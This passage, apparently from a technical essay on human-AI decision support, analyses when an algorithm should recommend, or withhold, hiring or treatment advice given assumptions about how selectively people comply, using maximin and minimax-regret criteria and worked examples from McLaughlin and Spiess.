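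For conditions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians decided correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Hiding those predictions recovered part of the loss. But clinicians who knew that a prediction had been withheld left more patients without a treatment they needed than when they worked without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this illness. Clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, so tiredness may explain some of the difference. Still, the study is direct evidence that people don't just return to the decisions they would have made without AI when an algorithm withholds its prediction.

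A user who stops making an effort is a harder case. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application when they had the better algorithm. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Lu and Tomlin, who show that a prediction tool may reduce the effort managers put into their own forecasts, and by Bastani and Cachon, who show that better AI can make it harder to motivate people to stay vigilant. Under this condition, less effort does no damage if it affects only recommendations the person follows anyway, but it does damage if the manager stops telephoning former employers altogether. Suppose the algorithm recommends rejecting low scorers and makes no recommendation about anyone else. If the manager complies every time, the firm gains 30. If she also stops making calls and hires everyone in the middle band, the gain falls to 5.

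The condition applies to the average over all such cases, so worse decisions on some applicants can be offset by better ones on others. A designer who finds this too optimistic could allow active decisions to be worse by some fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1 per applicant, the firm could lose 20 on the 200 applicants for whom the algorithm makes no recommendation, and the recommendations on the other 100 would have to guarantee a gain of at least 20.

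The skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi define is close to a direct measure of this. It compares someone who has just lost access to advice with someone who never had it. A trial can estimate it by taking the tool away from some users partway through, though the result is more informative about a tool that is withdrawn than about one that gives no advice on selected cases.

### Compliance on mistakes and on right decisions

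Monotonicity and the condition on active decisions still allow a manager who takes only the bad advice. The next condition links compliance to mistakes, the unassisted decisions whose reversal would have given a better outcome. For each combination of unassisted decision and recommendation,

P(C = 1 | mistake) ≥ κ · P(C = 1 | no mistake).

The selectivity κ is the designer's assumption about how well people choose which advice to take. If κ = 0, the condition excludes nothing. If κ = 1, people are at least as likely to comply on a case they would have got wrong as on one they would have got right, and if κ = 2 they are at least twice as likely. Selectivity is plausible because people tend both to make mistakes and to take advice when they are unsure. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, participants switched to the AI's guess less often when they were confident in their own and more often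 when they found the task difficult, which supports the link between doubt and taking advice. The argument does not apply to people who are confident when they make mistakes.

If nobody ever complied, κ would not matter, because no recommendation would change anything. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore add a compliance floor:

P(C = 1 | mistake) ≥ ε, with ε greater than 0.

The floor excludes users who distrust the algorithm so much that they never take its advice. Ignoring the advice doesn't lower the firm's result, but if the plausible set included these users, no rule could guarantee more than the unassisted result, and the maximin criterion would give no reason to prefer advising to not advising. The floor also implies some selectivity. Since compliance on right decisions can't exceed 100%, the ratio is always at least ε, and choosing a κ below ε adds no further restriction.

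The table gives the firm's worst result in two bands of the hiring example as conditions are added. Each result is calculated as if the band were the whole pool of applicants, so the condition on active decisions applies within each band.

| Conditions | Low band, "reject" | Middle band, "hire" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −90 | −40 |
| Monotonicity, and active decisions no worse on average | −35 | 10 |
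| The same, with κ = 1 | −30 | 20 |
| The same, with κ = 1 and ε = 0.2 | −24 | 20 |
| The same, with κ = 4 and ε = 0.2 | −23.25 | 45.25 |
| *Manager alone* | −30 | 45 |

In the low band, the manager hires 35 bad applicants and 5 good ones. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.2, in the worst case she drops a fifth of each group, avoiding 7 bad hires and losing 1 good one, for a net gain of 6. In the middle band, she rejects 10 good applicants and 35 bad ones. With κ = 1, in the worst case she follows every "hire" recommendation, for a net loss of 25. A maximin designer would therefore advise on low scorers and give no advice on middle scorers. With κ = 4, the same designer would advise on both, although the firm's data are unchanged. The next section derives the rule for any κ from these conditions.

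McLaughlin and Spiess also give a version for outcomes on any scale. It requires that, among cases with the same X and the same unassisted decision, compliance is not negatively correlated with the size of the mistake. This is close to κ = 1, but it applies to each kind of case separately, while the κ condition pools all cases that get the same recommendation, so one can hold when the other fails. Suppose the algorithm recommends rejecting both low and middle scorers, and the manager complies on 20% of the low scorers she would have hired, because they interview so well, and on 80% of the middle scorers. If her compliance doesn't depend on quality within a band, the correlation is zero in each. But across both bands she complies on 11 of 40 mistakes and on 41 of 55 right decisions, a ratio of 0.37.

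### What is known about selectivity

Many experiments ask people to make a decision, show them advice and then let them change their minds, so their results can be used to estimate a ratio like κ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases where the advice contradicts the first decision into four outcomes, according to whether that decision was right and whether the person kept it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) turns these into two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that people correct after right advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of right first decisions that they keep after wrong advice. In a yes-or-no task, advice that contradicts a decision is right exactly when the decision is wrong, so the observed ratio is relative AI reliance divided by one minus relative self-reliance. If contradictory advice led people to correct 60% of their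 wrong decisions and give up 30% of their right ones, the ratio would be 2. A ratio measured this way may not apply to a system that shows its advice from the start, because people who have already committed to an answer may defend it.

Without the first decisions, the ratio can be almost impossible to recover. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants using one interface followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With another interface, the rates were 77.4% and 35.4%. People followed the AI more often with the second interface but were no better at telling good advice from bad, since with both interfaces they followed right advice about 1.2 times as often as wrong advice.

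This number differs from κ because it also counts people as following advice that matches what they would have done anyway. With the first interface, if participants alone would have been right on half the trials of each kind, they complied on about 36% of the trials they would have got wrong and 12% of those they would have got right, for a ratio of 2.9. If they would have been right on 60%, the ratio is 0.7. Whether κ = 1 is a safe assumption therefore depends on a ten-point difference in unassisted accuracy, which can't be determined from the figures.

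Some people probably do fall below 1. According to *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people often blend their own judgement with the algorithm's, relying on it too much when their own insight is more valuable and too little when it is less so. This leads them to abandon correct decisions and keep mistaken ones. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the AI's information as independent of their own even when the two overlap, and so count the shared part twice. In one region of the model, people with AI do worse than people alone.

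An anchored user, who drifts towards whatever the algorithm recommends, need not violate the condition. If she complies equally often when her own decision is wrong and when it is right, her ratio is 1. It falls below 1 only if she gives up her own view more readily when it is right. Participants in the experiment by Chen and colleagues may have done this, since they used their private information less after seeing the AI's reasoning, but the results don't establish how often they gave up right decisions compared with wrong ones.

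### People who treat the advice as a default

All these conditions limit what people do without explaining why. Another approach is to start from people's motives and derive the plausible responses from them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) does this for people who see the recommendation as the default and fear blame if they depart from it and turn out to be wrong.

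Let p be a hiring manager's estimate of the probability that an applicant is bad, given everything she knows, including any recommendation. Rejecting a good applicant costs c₁ and hiring a bad one costs c₂. Without a recommendation, she expects hiring to cost p·c₂ and rejecting to cost (1 − p)·c₁, so she hires if p is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂). This threshold is 1/2 when both costs are 1.

Fear of blame shifts the cut-off. If the algorithm recommends rejecting the applicant and she hires him anyway, blame adds Δ₂ to her cost when the result is bad. Hiring then has an expected cost of p(c₂ + Δ₂), and she hires only if p is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂). If the algorithm recommends hiring and she rejects someone good, blame adds Δ₁ to her cost, so she hires if p is at most (c₁ + Δ₁)/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ₁). With all four costs equal to 1, the cut-off falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after a recommendation to reject and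 rises to 2/3 after a recommendation to hire.

The firm does not share her fear, so it loses whenever the new cut-offs change her decision. Suppose that, after a "reject", she still puts the chance that an applicant is bad at 40%. The firm would want her to hire him, since its expected loss is 0.4 from hiring and 0.6 from rejecting, but she rejects him. Her estimate already takes the recommendation into account, as it should, so moving her cut-off as well makes her follow the advice too much.

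Advice can then be worse than no advice. Suppose the manager's own information puts the chance that an applicant is bad at either 40% or 60%, equally often, and she knows that the algorithm's recommendations are no better than a coin toss. Without advice, she makes the wrong decision 40% of the time. With advice, she follows every recommendation, because both probabilities lie between the cut-offs of 1/3 and 2/3, and she is wrong half the time.

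McLaughlin and Spiess give two sources for the extra costs. The first is institutional. When a patient comes to harm or a hire turns out poorly, the doctor or manager will find the decision harder to justify if it went against the algorithm. These costs are often unequal. In hiring, Δ₂ is probably larger than Δ₁ because nobody sees how well a rejected applicant would have done. The second source is psychological. In prospect theory, people judge results against a reference point and give losses more weight than gains. If the reference point is the result of following the recommendation and losses count λ times as much as gains, the extra costs are (λ − 1)c₁ and (λ − 1)c₂. Setting all costs to 1 therefore describes someone for whom losses count double.

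People may also dislike any departure from advice, whether or not it ends badly. With c₁ = c₂ = 1, a flat penalty of 1/3 for each departure gives the same cut-offs of 1/3 and 2/3, so a designer who sees only the decisions can't tell this motive from fear of blame for a bad result. But if the penalty is large, someone who dislikes any departure may follow a recommendation she knows to be wrong, while someone who fears only blame will not. The pull of the default may also bring the manager's decisions closer to what the firm wants if she prefers applicants she gets on with.

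### Why silence helps

If people feel no pressure when the algorithm makes no recommendation, the designer can remove the distortion by withholding recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess give an example in which the manager's impression of an applicant and the algorithm's score are independent numbers, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Higher numbers are worse, and the applicant is bad if the two add up to at least 1. Without the algorithm, the manager hires if her number is at most 1/2, and she is wrong 25% of the time.

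The table gives her error rate with advice when both ordinary costs are 1. In one design, the algorithm recommends hiring if its score is at most 1/2 and rejecting otherwise. In the other, it recommends hiring for the lowest third of scores and rejecting for the highest third, and makes no recommendation in between.

| Design | No fear of blame | Extra costs of 1 | Unlimited fear |
|---|---|---|---|
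| Advice on every applicant | 12.5% | 13.9% | 25% |
| Silence in the middle third | 8.3% | 9.0% | 13.9% |

Letting the algorithm stay silent helps even a manager without fear, because three possible messages carry more information than two. It helps a fearful manager more, because she can also return to her normal cut-off in the cases where the algorithm is least certain. The gain is 4.2 percentage points without fear, 4.9 with extra costs of 1 and 11.1 with unlimited fear.

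McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if the person faces no extra penalty when the algorithm is silent, some rule does at least as well as both the person alone and the algorithm alone. A rule that is always silent does as well as the person alone. A rule that always recommends the algorithm's best decision does at least as well as the algorithm, because a person who fears blame overrides it only when she is very sure. They also show that the designer should give a recommendation less often if deviating from it carries an especially high penalty, but they prove this only for small extra penalties and under some regularity conditions.

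The model satisfies the earlier conditions. The manager's cut-off is lowest after a "reject" and highest after a "hire", as monotonicity requires. When the algorithm advises on everyone, it recommends rejecting some applicants the manager would hire on her own, and half of these are bad. Without fear she drops three quarters of the bad ones and one quarter of the good ones, so her selectivity, the ratio of these shares, is 3. With extra costs of 1 she drops 8/9 and 4/9, a ratio of 2. With unlimited fear she drops them all, and the ratio is 1. If her estimates are accurate, the ratio can't go lower, because the applicants she considers riskier, and therefore drops, really are riskier. A ratio below 1 requires mistaken beliefs, such as counting shared information twice.

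A designer who accepts this account of people's motives may still not know how strong those motives are, but she could try to find out by watching which recommendations people follow. Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026) study this in *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, for several people whose choices affect one another. If people sometimes choose any action that is at least as good for them as the recommended one, the designer can learn their preferences up to a change of scale. But if they always choose their best action, she cannot learn some differences in preferences, however many recommendations she tries.

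Without such data, the plausible set contains one response for every size of the extra costs. For any fixed rule, the designer's loss never falls as these costs rise, so the worst case is unlimited costs, where people follow every recommendation unless they are certain it is wrong. In the example, the best rule with two cut-offs for this worst case recommends hiring in the lowest quarter of scores, recommends rejecting in the highest quarter and is silent in between, which guarantees an error rate of at most 12.5%. It is also the triage rule, since following the algorithm beats the manager's unassisted decision in exactly those two quarters.

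## The rule that learns from unassisted mistakes

The conditions on active decisions and compliance leave infinitely many plausible responses, but a few lines of algebra are enough to find the worst one. McLaughlin and Spiess find it for a designer who knows the unassisted decision and both potential outcomes for each kind of past case. The resulting rule advises against a person's usual choice where she has been wrong often enough, and makes no recommendation elsewhere.

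### Mistakes corrected and mistakes created

In the worst case, the manager's active decisions are exactly as good as her unassisted ones. The gain then comes only from applicants for whom she follows advice that contradicts her unassisted decision. In each of these cases, following the advice either corrects a mistake or creates one.

Suppose the algorithm recommends rejecting every applicant of type x. Let h be the share of them she would hire unassisted, and m₁ the share of those hires that are mistakes. Hiring a bad applicant costs c₂ and rejecting a good one costs c₁. She complies on a share a of her mistakes and a share b of her right decisions. The average gain per applicant of type x is

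h · [c₂ · a · m₁ − c₁ · b · (1 − m₁)].

The first term counts the bad hires she now avoids, and the second counts the good ones she now loses. In the supervisor firm's low band, she hires 40 of 100 applicants, and 35 of those hires are bad, so h = 0.4 and m₁ = 0.875. If she always complies, the gain is 0.4 × (0.875 − 0.125) = 0.3 per applicant, or 30 for the band.

The designer does not know a or b, only that a is at least κ times b and at least ε. For any a, the worst case has b as high as it can go, which is a/κ. The gain is then

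a · h · [c₂m₁ − c₁(1 − m₁)/κ].

The sign of the bracket doesn't depend on a. If it is positive, compliance helps the firm, so the worst manager complies as little as the floor allows and a = ε. If it is negative, compliance hurts, and the worst manager complies as much as she can. The designer then does better to make no recommendation, which cannot lose anything. The bracket is at least zero when

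m₁ ≥ c₁ / (c₁ + κc₂).

The same reasoning applies to a recommendation to hire, which matters only for applicants she would otherwise reject. Advising her to hire cannot lose anything when m₀, the share of her rejections that are mistakes, is at least c₂ / (κc₁ + c₂).

This calculation treats each type separately, while the condition on κ pools all applicants who have the same unassisted decision and get the same recommendation. The best rule is the same either way, because the firm's result depends only on how many mistakes are corrected and created in total. But the guarantee then holds only for the pool as a whole, so the manager could meet the condition overall and still abandon mainly her correct decisions about one type, leaving the firm worse off on that type than before.

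### The algorithm

McLaughlin and Spiess call their Algorithm 1 "learning from mistakes". For each type, it compares both mistake shares with their thresholds.

| Enough mistakes among hires? | Enough mistakes among rejections? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Reject |
| No | Yes | Hire |
| No | No | None |
| Yes | Yes | The one with the larger guaranteed gain |

The guaranteed gains per applicant are

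- for "reject": ε · h · [c₂m₁ − c₁(1 − m₁)/κ]
- for "hire": ε · (1 − h) · [c₁m₀ − c₂(1 − m₀)/κ].

By Theorem 1 in the paper, no other rule has a better worst case, given monotonicity, the condition on active decisions, κ and ε. This assumes the designer is free to use the rule. If the software must always recommend something, or the rule must be a single cut-off on a score, she has to compare the rules she can use by their total guarantees.

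With equal costs, both thresholds are 1/(1 + κ). When κ = 0.5, the algorithm advises against a kind of decision if at least 67% of such decisions were mistakes. This threshold falls to 50% when κ = 1, 33% when κ = 2 and 20% when κ = 4. Unequal costs move the two thresholds in opposite directions. If a bad hire costs three times as much as a missed good one and κ = 1, the algorithm recommends rejection when at least a quarter of the manager's hires are mistakes, but recommends hiring only when at least three quarters of her rejections are mistakes.

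The floor ε multiplies both guarantees, so it affects how much the firm is sure to gain but not which recommendation is best. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how often people follow advice, only that they sometimes do and how well they choose when to follow it.

For the supervisor firm, the algorithm recommends rejecting low scorers once κ reaches 1/7 and hiring middle scorers once κ reaches 3.5, which is why advice on the middle band helped at κ = 4 but not at κ = 1. More surprisingly, it recommends rejecting high scorers once κ reaches 9, though only 10 of the 100 are bad. Without advice, the manager hires all 100. At κ = 20 and ε = 0.2, the advice leads her to reject at least a fifth of the 10 bad applicants and, in the worst case, a hundredth of the 90 good ones, for a net gain of 1.1.

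As a prediction, "reject" is wrong for nine out of ten of these applicants. It helps only by prompting the manager to take a second look, and only if she almost never gives way when she was right. The formula keeps κ the same for every rule, but a manager who discovers that most of the advice is wrong may start to ignore it or, worse, stop trusting the good advice on low scorers. The rules for high κ are the most likely to change her behaviour, even though they rely on it staying the same.

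### Triage as a special case

If κ = 1, the worst manager complies equally often on her mistakes and on her right decisions. Her compliance then has the same average effect as replacing all her decisions of that kind with the recommended action, but smaller, so the guarantee has the same sign as the triage comparison. McLaughlin and Spiess prove in their Proposition 3 that the two rules are identical.

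Their proof starts from the triage rule's comparison of the three options. It shows that "reject" is at least as good as no recommendation exactly when m₁ is at least c₁/(c₁ + c₂), the algorithm's threshold at κ = 1. It also shows the corresponding result for "hire".

This is a much better justification for the triage rule than the first argument, which assumed that people follow every recommendation. The new argument covers people who follow only a small share, as long as they are at least as likely to accept a recommendation when their own decision was wrong as when it was right.

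Proposition 2 extends the result to outcomes on any scale. Let M be the amount by which reversing the unassisted decision would change the outcome, so that M is positive for a mistake and negative for a right decision. Among cases with the same X and the same unassisted decision, the average of C · M, which is the effect of advice against that decision, is

Cov(C, M) + P(C = 1) · E[M].

Proposition 2 assumes that the covariance is not negative and that P(C = 1) is between ε and 1. Advising against the decision therefore gains at least ε · E[M] if E[M] is positive, but could lose as much as |E[M]| if E[M] is negative. The designer should advise against the decision only when E[M] is positive, which is again the triage rule.

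On such a scale, a few large mistakes can outweigh many right decisions. Suppose a doctor would not treat a group of patients, and treatment would extend the lives of 30% of them by six months and shorten the lives of the other 70% by one month. The doctor is right about most of the group, but E[M] is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1 months, so the triage rule recommends treatment. The guarantee is positive only if the doctor's compliance is not negatively correlated with the size of the benefit. This is a stricter condition than being right more often than wrong.

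Raghu and colleagues argued that good triage depends on estimating human and algorithmic error for each case. For κ = 1, the designer needs only the average result of each option for each type. For any other κ, she must also know how the person's errors divide between wrong hires and wrong rejections, because the algorithm weights mistakes and correct decisions differently.

### Five types of applicant

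McLaughlin and Spiess apply the algorithm to data from an online experiment in which people made hiring decisions about 25 imaginary applicants. Each applicant had a personality type, from A to E, and a role he had applied for, which together determined whether he was a good hire. The participants saw the role and the algorithm saw the type. The mistake shares come from roughly 3,000 decisions by about 120 participants who worked without recommendations. Each type makes up a fifth of the applicants, and the two kinds of mistake count equally.

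With equal costs, a recommendation to hire passes its threshold when κ is at least (1 − m₀)/m₀, and a recommendation to reject when κ is at least (1 − m₁)/m₁. For type C, 58% of the rejections were mistakes, so the threshold for recommending a hire is 0.42/0.58 = 0.72. The table gives the shares, published to two decimals, and the thresholds calculated from them.

| Type | Share hired (h) | Mistakes among hires (m₁) | Mistakes among rejections (m₀) | "Hire" passes from κ = | "Reject" passes from κ = |
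|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 15.7 | 1.33 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 13.3 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 11.5 |
| D | 0.68 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 | never |
| E | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.78 |

All applicants of type D are good, so every rejection was a mistake and a recommendation to hire cannot turn a right decision into a wrong one. The algorithm therefore recommends hiring them however small κ is. It also recommends hiring type C once κ reaches 0.72, type E at 0.89 and type B at 0.92. At κ = 1 it recommends hiring everyone except type A, for whom it makes no recommendation.

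Type A shows how the person's own information affects the rule. Only 40% of type A applicants are good, so an algorithm deciding alone would reject them all and be wrong 40% of the time. The participants were wrong only about 31% of the time because they could see the role, so they would do worse if they followed advice to reject every type A applicant. The algorithm still recommends rejection from κ = 1.33, because participants would then correct enough bad hires for each good one they lose. The resulting rule rejects type A and hires everyone else, which is the automation benchmark.

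Type E passes both thresholds from κ = 1.78, and the algorithm has to compare the two guarantees. Per applicant, they are

- for "hire": ε · 0.33 · (0.53 − 0.47/κ) = ε · (0.175 − 0.155/κ)
- for "reject": ε · 0.67 · (0.36 − 0.64/κ) = ε · (0.241 − 0.429/κ).

At κ = 2, the first is 0.097ε and the second is 0.027ε. They are equal at κ = (0.429 − 0.155)/(0.241 − 0.175), or about 4.1, and above that the algorithm recommends rejection instead of a hire. Rounding in the shares alone could move this crossing point anywhere between about 3.6 and 4.8.

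The switch happens even though 60% of type E applicants are good, because as κ grows, the terms divided by κ vanish and only the number of mistakes each recommendation could correct still matters. Participants hired a bad type E applicant 24% of the time and rejected a good one 17% of the time, so advising a very selective person against hiring could correct more mistakes. As κ approaches zero, the algorithm advises only against decisions that are always wrong.

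Types B and C are identical by design, both in outcomes and in how outcomes depend on the role. Their thresholds differ only because participants happened to reject slightly different applicants. This noise makes the algorithm treat the two types differently when κ is between 0.72 and 0.92. Pooling them gives a single threshold of 0.81.

The experiment also tested a rule called "Triage", which recommends rejecting type A and hiring D and E, and makes no recommendation on B and C. McLaughlin and Spiess designed it for an ideal person who uses the role perfectly when deciding alone. It differs from the rule for κ = 1, which starts from the decisions people actually made, including their errors. An ideal person needs no help with B and C, but the participants rejected about a third of them, and more than half of those rejections were mistakes.

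### A gap when the compliance floor is high

Theorem 1 allows any κ from zero up and any ε up to 1, but its proof seems to work only if ε is no larger than κ, a condition McLaughlin and Spiess do not state. The last step of the proof sets compliance on right decisions to ε/κ, which is impossibly above 100% if ε is larger than κ. The calculated worst case is then worse than any real response, and the algorithm withholds advice that is certain to help.

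Suppose that costs are equal, κ = 0 and ε = 0.5, and that 80% of the manager's hires of some type are mistakes. The threshold is 1/(1 + 0) = 100%, so the algorithm makes no recommendation. But if it recommended rejection for ten such hires, eight of them bad, she would have to drop at least four of the bad ones and at worst would also drop both good ones. Even in this worst case allowed by the conditions, the firm gains 4 − 2 = 2, or 0.2 per hire, so recommending rejection is better than making no recommendation.

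The proof sets aside κ = 0, but the problem also occurs at other values. With κ = 0.1, the threshold is 91%, the algorithm still makes no recommendation, and advising still guarantees 0.2.

The theorem holds for all values if κ in the algorithm is replaced with the larger of κ and ε, because the floor already implies a ratio of at least ε. With κ set to 0.5, the threshold is 67%, and the algorithm recommends rejection in the example. The change doesn't affect a designer who assumes κ ≥ 1, because ε can't be more than 1, or Proposition 2, which doesn't use κ. It matters for a cautious designer who expects people to follow most advice but doubts that they choose well. If she set κ = 0.5 and ε = 0.8 in the experiment, the printed algorithm would advise only on type D, and the corrected one would also advise on type C.

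### Unassisted decisions cannot reveal κ

The five-type example produces several quite different rules from the same data. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that they could not have told from the unassisted decisions alone which rule would do best.

The choice can matter a lot. The table below shows the share of correct decisions that three of the rules would achieve with the experiment's applicants, assuming participants followed the advice in every case they had gotten wrong without it. The columns vary how often participants also followed the advice in cases they had gotten right. Whenever they didn't follow it, they are assumed to decide as they did without it. Without advice, 69.7% of decisions were correct.

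| Rule | Best for κ | Gives up every right decision (ratio 1) | Gives up half (ratio 2) | Gives up a fifth (ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice on A, hire B to E | 0.92 to 1.33 | 77.9% | 82.5% | 85.2% |
| Reject A, hire B to E | 1.33 to 4.1 | 76.0% | 84.4% | 89.4% |
| Reject A and E, hire B to D | above 4.1 | 71.9% | 83.0% | 89.7% |

Each rule is best in the column that fits its κ, but some wrong guesses do more harm than others. A designer who assumes a ratio above 4.1 when the true ratio is 1 does six percentage points worse than the best rule, while one who uses the automation benchmark is never more than two points behind. All three rules improve on unassisted decisions in every column, though this is partly luck. In the first column, advice to reject makes results worse for types A and E, but gains on the other types outweigh these losses.

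Other experiments give a rough idea of κ. Across ten datasets, Berger estimated that people who disagreed with an algorithm adopted its judgement 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.7. For the five types, this ratio would lead to the automation benchmark. Some of the datasets lacked people's first decisions, so Berger inferred how often people switched by comparing those who had advice with those who did not.

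Berger also uses signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong from her general willingness to accept advice. κ depends on both. By this measure, someone who accepts 80% of right advice and 66% of wrong advice is as good at telling them apart as someone who accepts 34% and 20%. But the first person's ratio is only 1.2, so the algorithm would stop recommending that she reject type A. If people come to trust a system more without getting better at spotting its errors, κ falls, and a rule that was safe at launch may become unsafe.

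The way a system presents its advice can have this effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. Showing people that the two assessments agreed made them follow the advice more often, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not.

A designer could try to measure the ratio on a comparable group of users, but even small changes in presentation may alter it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, and then chose again. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, a ratio of 1.4. Among participants who had used AI before and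 saw the reasons for the suggestion as a bar chart, the shares were 53% and 59%, a ratio of 0.9. These participants were only part of a group of 63, and the analysis was exploratory, so the exact figure is uncertain. Taken at face value, a ratio of 1.4 would lead to recommendations on all five types, while 0.9 would lead to silence on A and B.

A designer who uses such estimates has two further problems. First, κ is meant to be a lower limit that holds for her own users, but an experiment reports an average, and some groups of users will fall below it. Second, the condition must hold separately for advice to hire and advice to reject, and the two ratios may differ. A manager who fears blame for a bad hire may give in to "reject" even when she was right to want the applicant, and be much more careful with "hire". The derivation still works with a different κ for each direction, since each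 threshold uses only its own. But the designer must then assume two numbers, and her file of past decisions contains no information about either.

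## What changes when the rule is judged by regret

With κ = 1, the maximin rule gives no advice on type A applicants, although 43% of the participants' hires of that type were mistakes. Advice to reject could remove all of those mistakes, or it could make participants drop more good applicants than bad ones. Only the second possibility matters under maximin. Regret, the shortfall from the best rule for the true response, also includes the mistakes that remain when the rule gives no advice. McLaughlin and Spiess do not study regret, so the results below for recommendation rules are not in their paper, though they follow from its conditions.

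Whether regret leads to different advice depends on what a person's response to one rule implies about her response to another.

### If every rule has its own response

McLaughlin and Spiess let the response vary from rule to rule, so the manager may follow one rule blindly and use another perfectly. In that case minimax regret and maximin select the same rule:

1. The regret of a rule f under a response model is the best result that any rule gives under that model, minus the result of f.
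2. Responses to different rules are unconnected. The worst case for f therefore combines the worst response to f with the most favourable response to every other rule.
3. Let B be the highest result that any rule could bring under any plausible response. In its worst case, f competes with B, and so does every other rule.
4. The largest regret of f is B minus the result that f guarantees. Since B is the same for all rules, the smallest regret belongs to the rule with the highest guarantee, which is the maximin rule.

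In the supervisor firm, the manager alone earns 95. Hiring all 160 good applicants and nobody else would earn 160, so B is 65. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.2, advice to reject low scorers guarantees a gain of 6, so its largest regret is 59. Silence on everyone guarantees a gain of 0, so its largest regret is 65. Advice to reject low scorers and hire middle ones could lose 19, so its largest regret is 84. Regret therefore ranks the three rules in the same order as maximin.

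Step 3 needs at least two rules that can reach B, because a rule cannot be its own rival. The interface is part of the rule, so the same advice shown on a different screen counts as the second rule.

The agreement is weak evidence for either criterion. One rule that could reach 160 recommends rejecting every high scorer and makes no recommendation for anyone else. The conditions limit how bad the manager's decisions can be but not how good, so they allow her to follow this advice only for the ten bad high scorers and judge all the other applicants perfectly. If nothing connects her responses to different rules, regret compares each rule with unrealistic outcomes like this one, and the firm can't use the figure of 59 to judge what it might be missing.

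### If people respond to every rule in the same way

The criteria give different results under invariance across rules, where the response to a recommendation doesn't depend on the rule behind it. McLaughlin and Spiess treat working alone as a rule that never recommends anything, so invariance also makes active decisions (those made without a recommendation) the same as unassisted ones. Under invariance, the compliance conditions must also hold within each type, because they must hold for every rule, including one that advises on a single type. The designer can then calculate regret one type at a time.

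In one example, the manager always rejects applicants from a certain group, although a share q of them are good. Both kinds of mistake have a loss of 1, κ = 1, and ε is close to zero.

If the designer advises and q is below one half, the worst response is to follow every recommendation. The firm then gains q from the good hires and loses 1 − q from the bad ones, so it ends up 1 − 2q worse off than with silence. If the designer stays silent, the worst case is a manager who would have followed only the good recommendations, and the firm misses a gain of q. Advising carries no more regret than silence when 1 − 2q is at most q, so under minimax regret the designer advises once q reaches 1/3. Under maximin, the designer advises only once q reaches 1/2, where the possible loss disappears.

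For other values of κ, the same steps give a regret threshold of 1/(1 + 2κ) when κ ≥ 1 and 1/(2 + κ) when κ < 1.

| κ | Maximin advises from a mistake share of | Minimax regret advises from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 11% |

As κ approaches zero, the maximin threshold rises to 100%, but the regret threshold rises only to 50%. Under minimax regret, a designer who assumes nothing about how well people choose would therefore still advise against a decision that is wrong more often than right. Both thresholds also depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a bad hire is three times as harmful as a missed good one and κ = 1, the share of rejections that must be mistaken before the designer recommends "hire" is 75% under maximin and 60% under minimax regret.

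### The five types again

In most groups the person hires some applicants and rejects others, so the designer has three options with uncertain results. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for choosing among several treatments when the data only narrow the average result of each to a range. An option's worst-case regret is the highest upper bound among its rivals minus its own lower bound. This can overstate regret if the same unknown moves the results of two options together. That does not happen here, because "hire" affects only applicants the person would reject and "reject" affects only those she would hire, so the two gains can vary independently.

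For type A, advice to reject could correct the 29% of decisions that are bad hires. If participants followed it every time, they would also lose the 38% that are good hires, for a net loss of 9 points, so the gain from this advice lies between −0.09 and 0.29. Advice to hire has a gain between −0.29 and 0.02, and silence has a gain of exactly 0. Advice to reject has a largest regret of 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11, compared with 0.29 for silence.

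The table gives these figures for the participants' unassisted decisions, with κ = 1 and ε close to zero. A regret of 0.10 means ten correct decisions lost per hundred applicants of that type.

| Type | Regret of silence | Regret of "hire" | Regret of "reject" | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.11 | Silence | Reject |
| B | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.75 | Hire | Hire |
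| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | Hire | Hire |
| D | 0.32 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Hire | Hire |
| E | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | Hire | Hire (near tie) |

Minimax regret selects the automation benchmark, which maximin selects only when κ is at least 1.33. Across all five types, the maximin rule could fall up to 12.6 percentage points short of the best rule, and the minimax-regret rule up to 9.1. However, the minimax-regret rule lacks the maximin rule's guarantee. If participants followed every "reject" and ignored almost every "hire", their accuracy would drop from 69.7% to 67.8%.

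"Hire" and silence tie for type E because the designer can also recommend "reject". Without that option, "hire" would have a regret of 0 and silence a regret of 0.17. But participants might have used "reject" very selectively, which would have gained 0.24, and both "hire" and silence miss that gain. "Hire" is still the better choice. Since 53% of the rejections were mistakes, it can't do worse than silence at κ = 1, and even a small compliance floor makes it strictly better.

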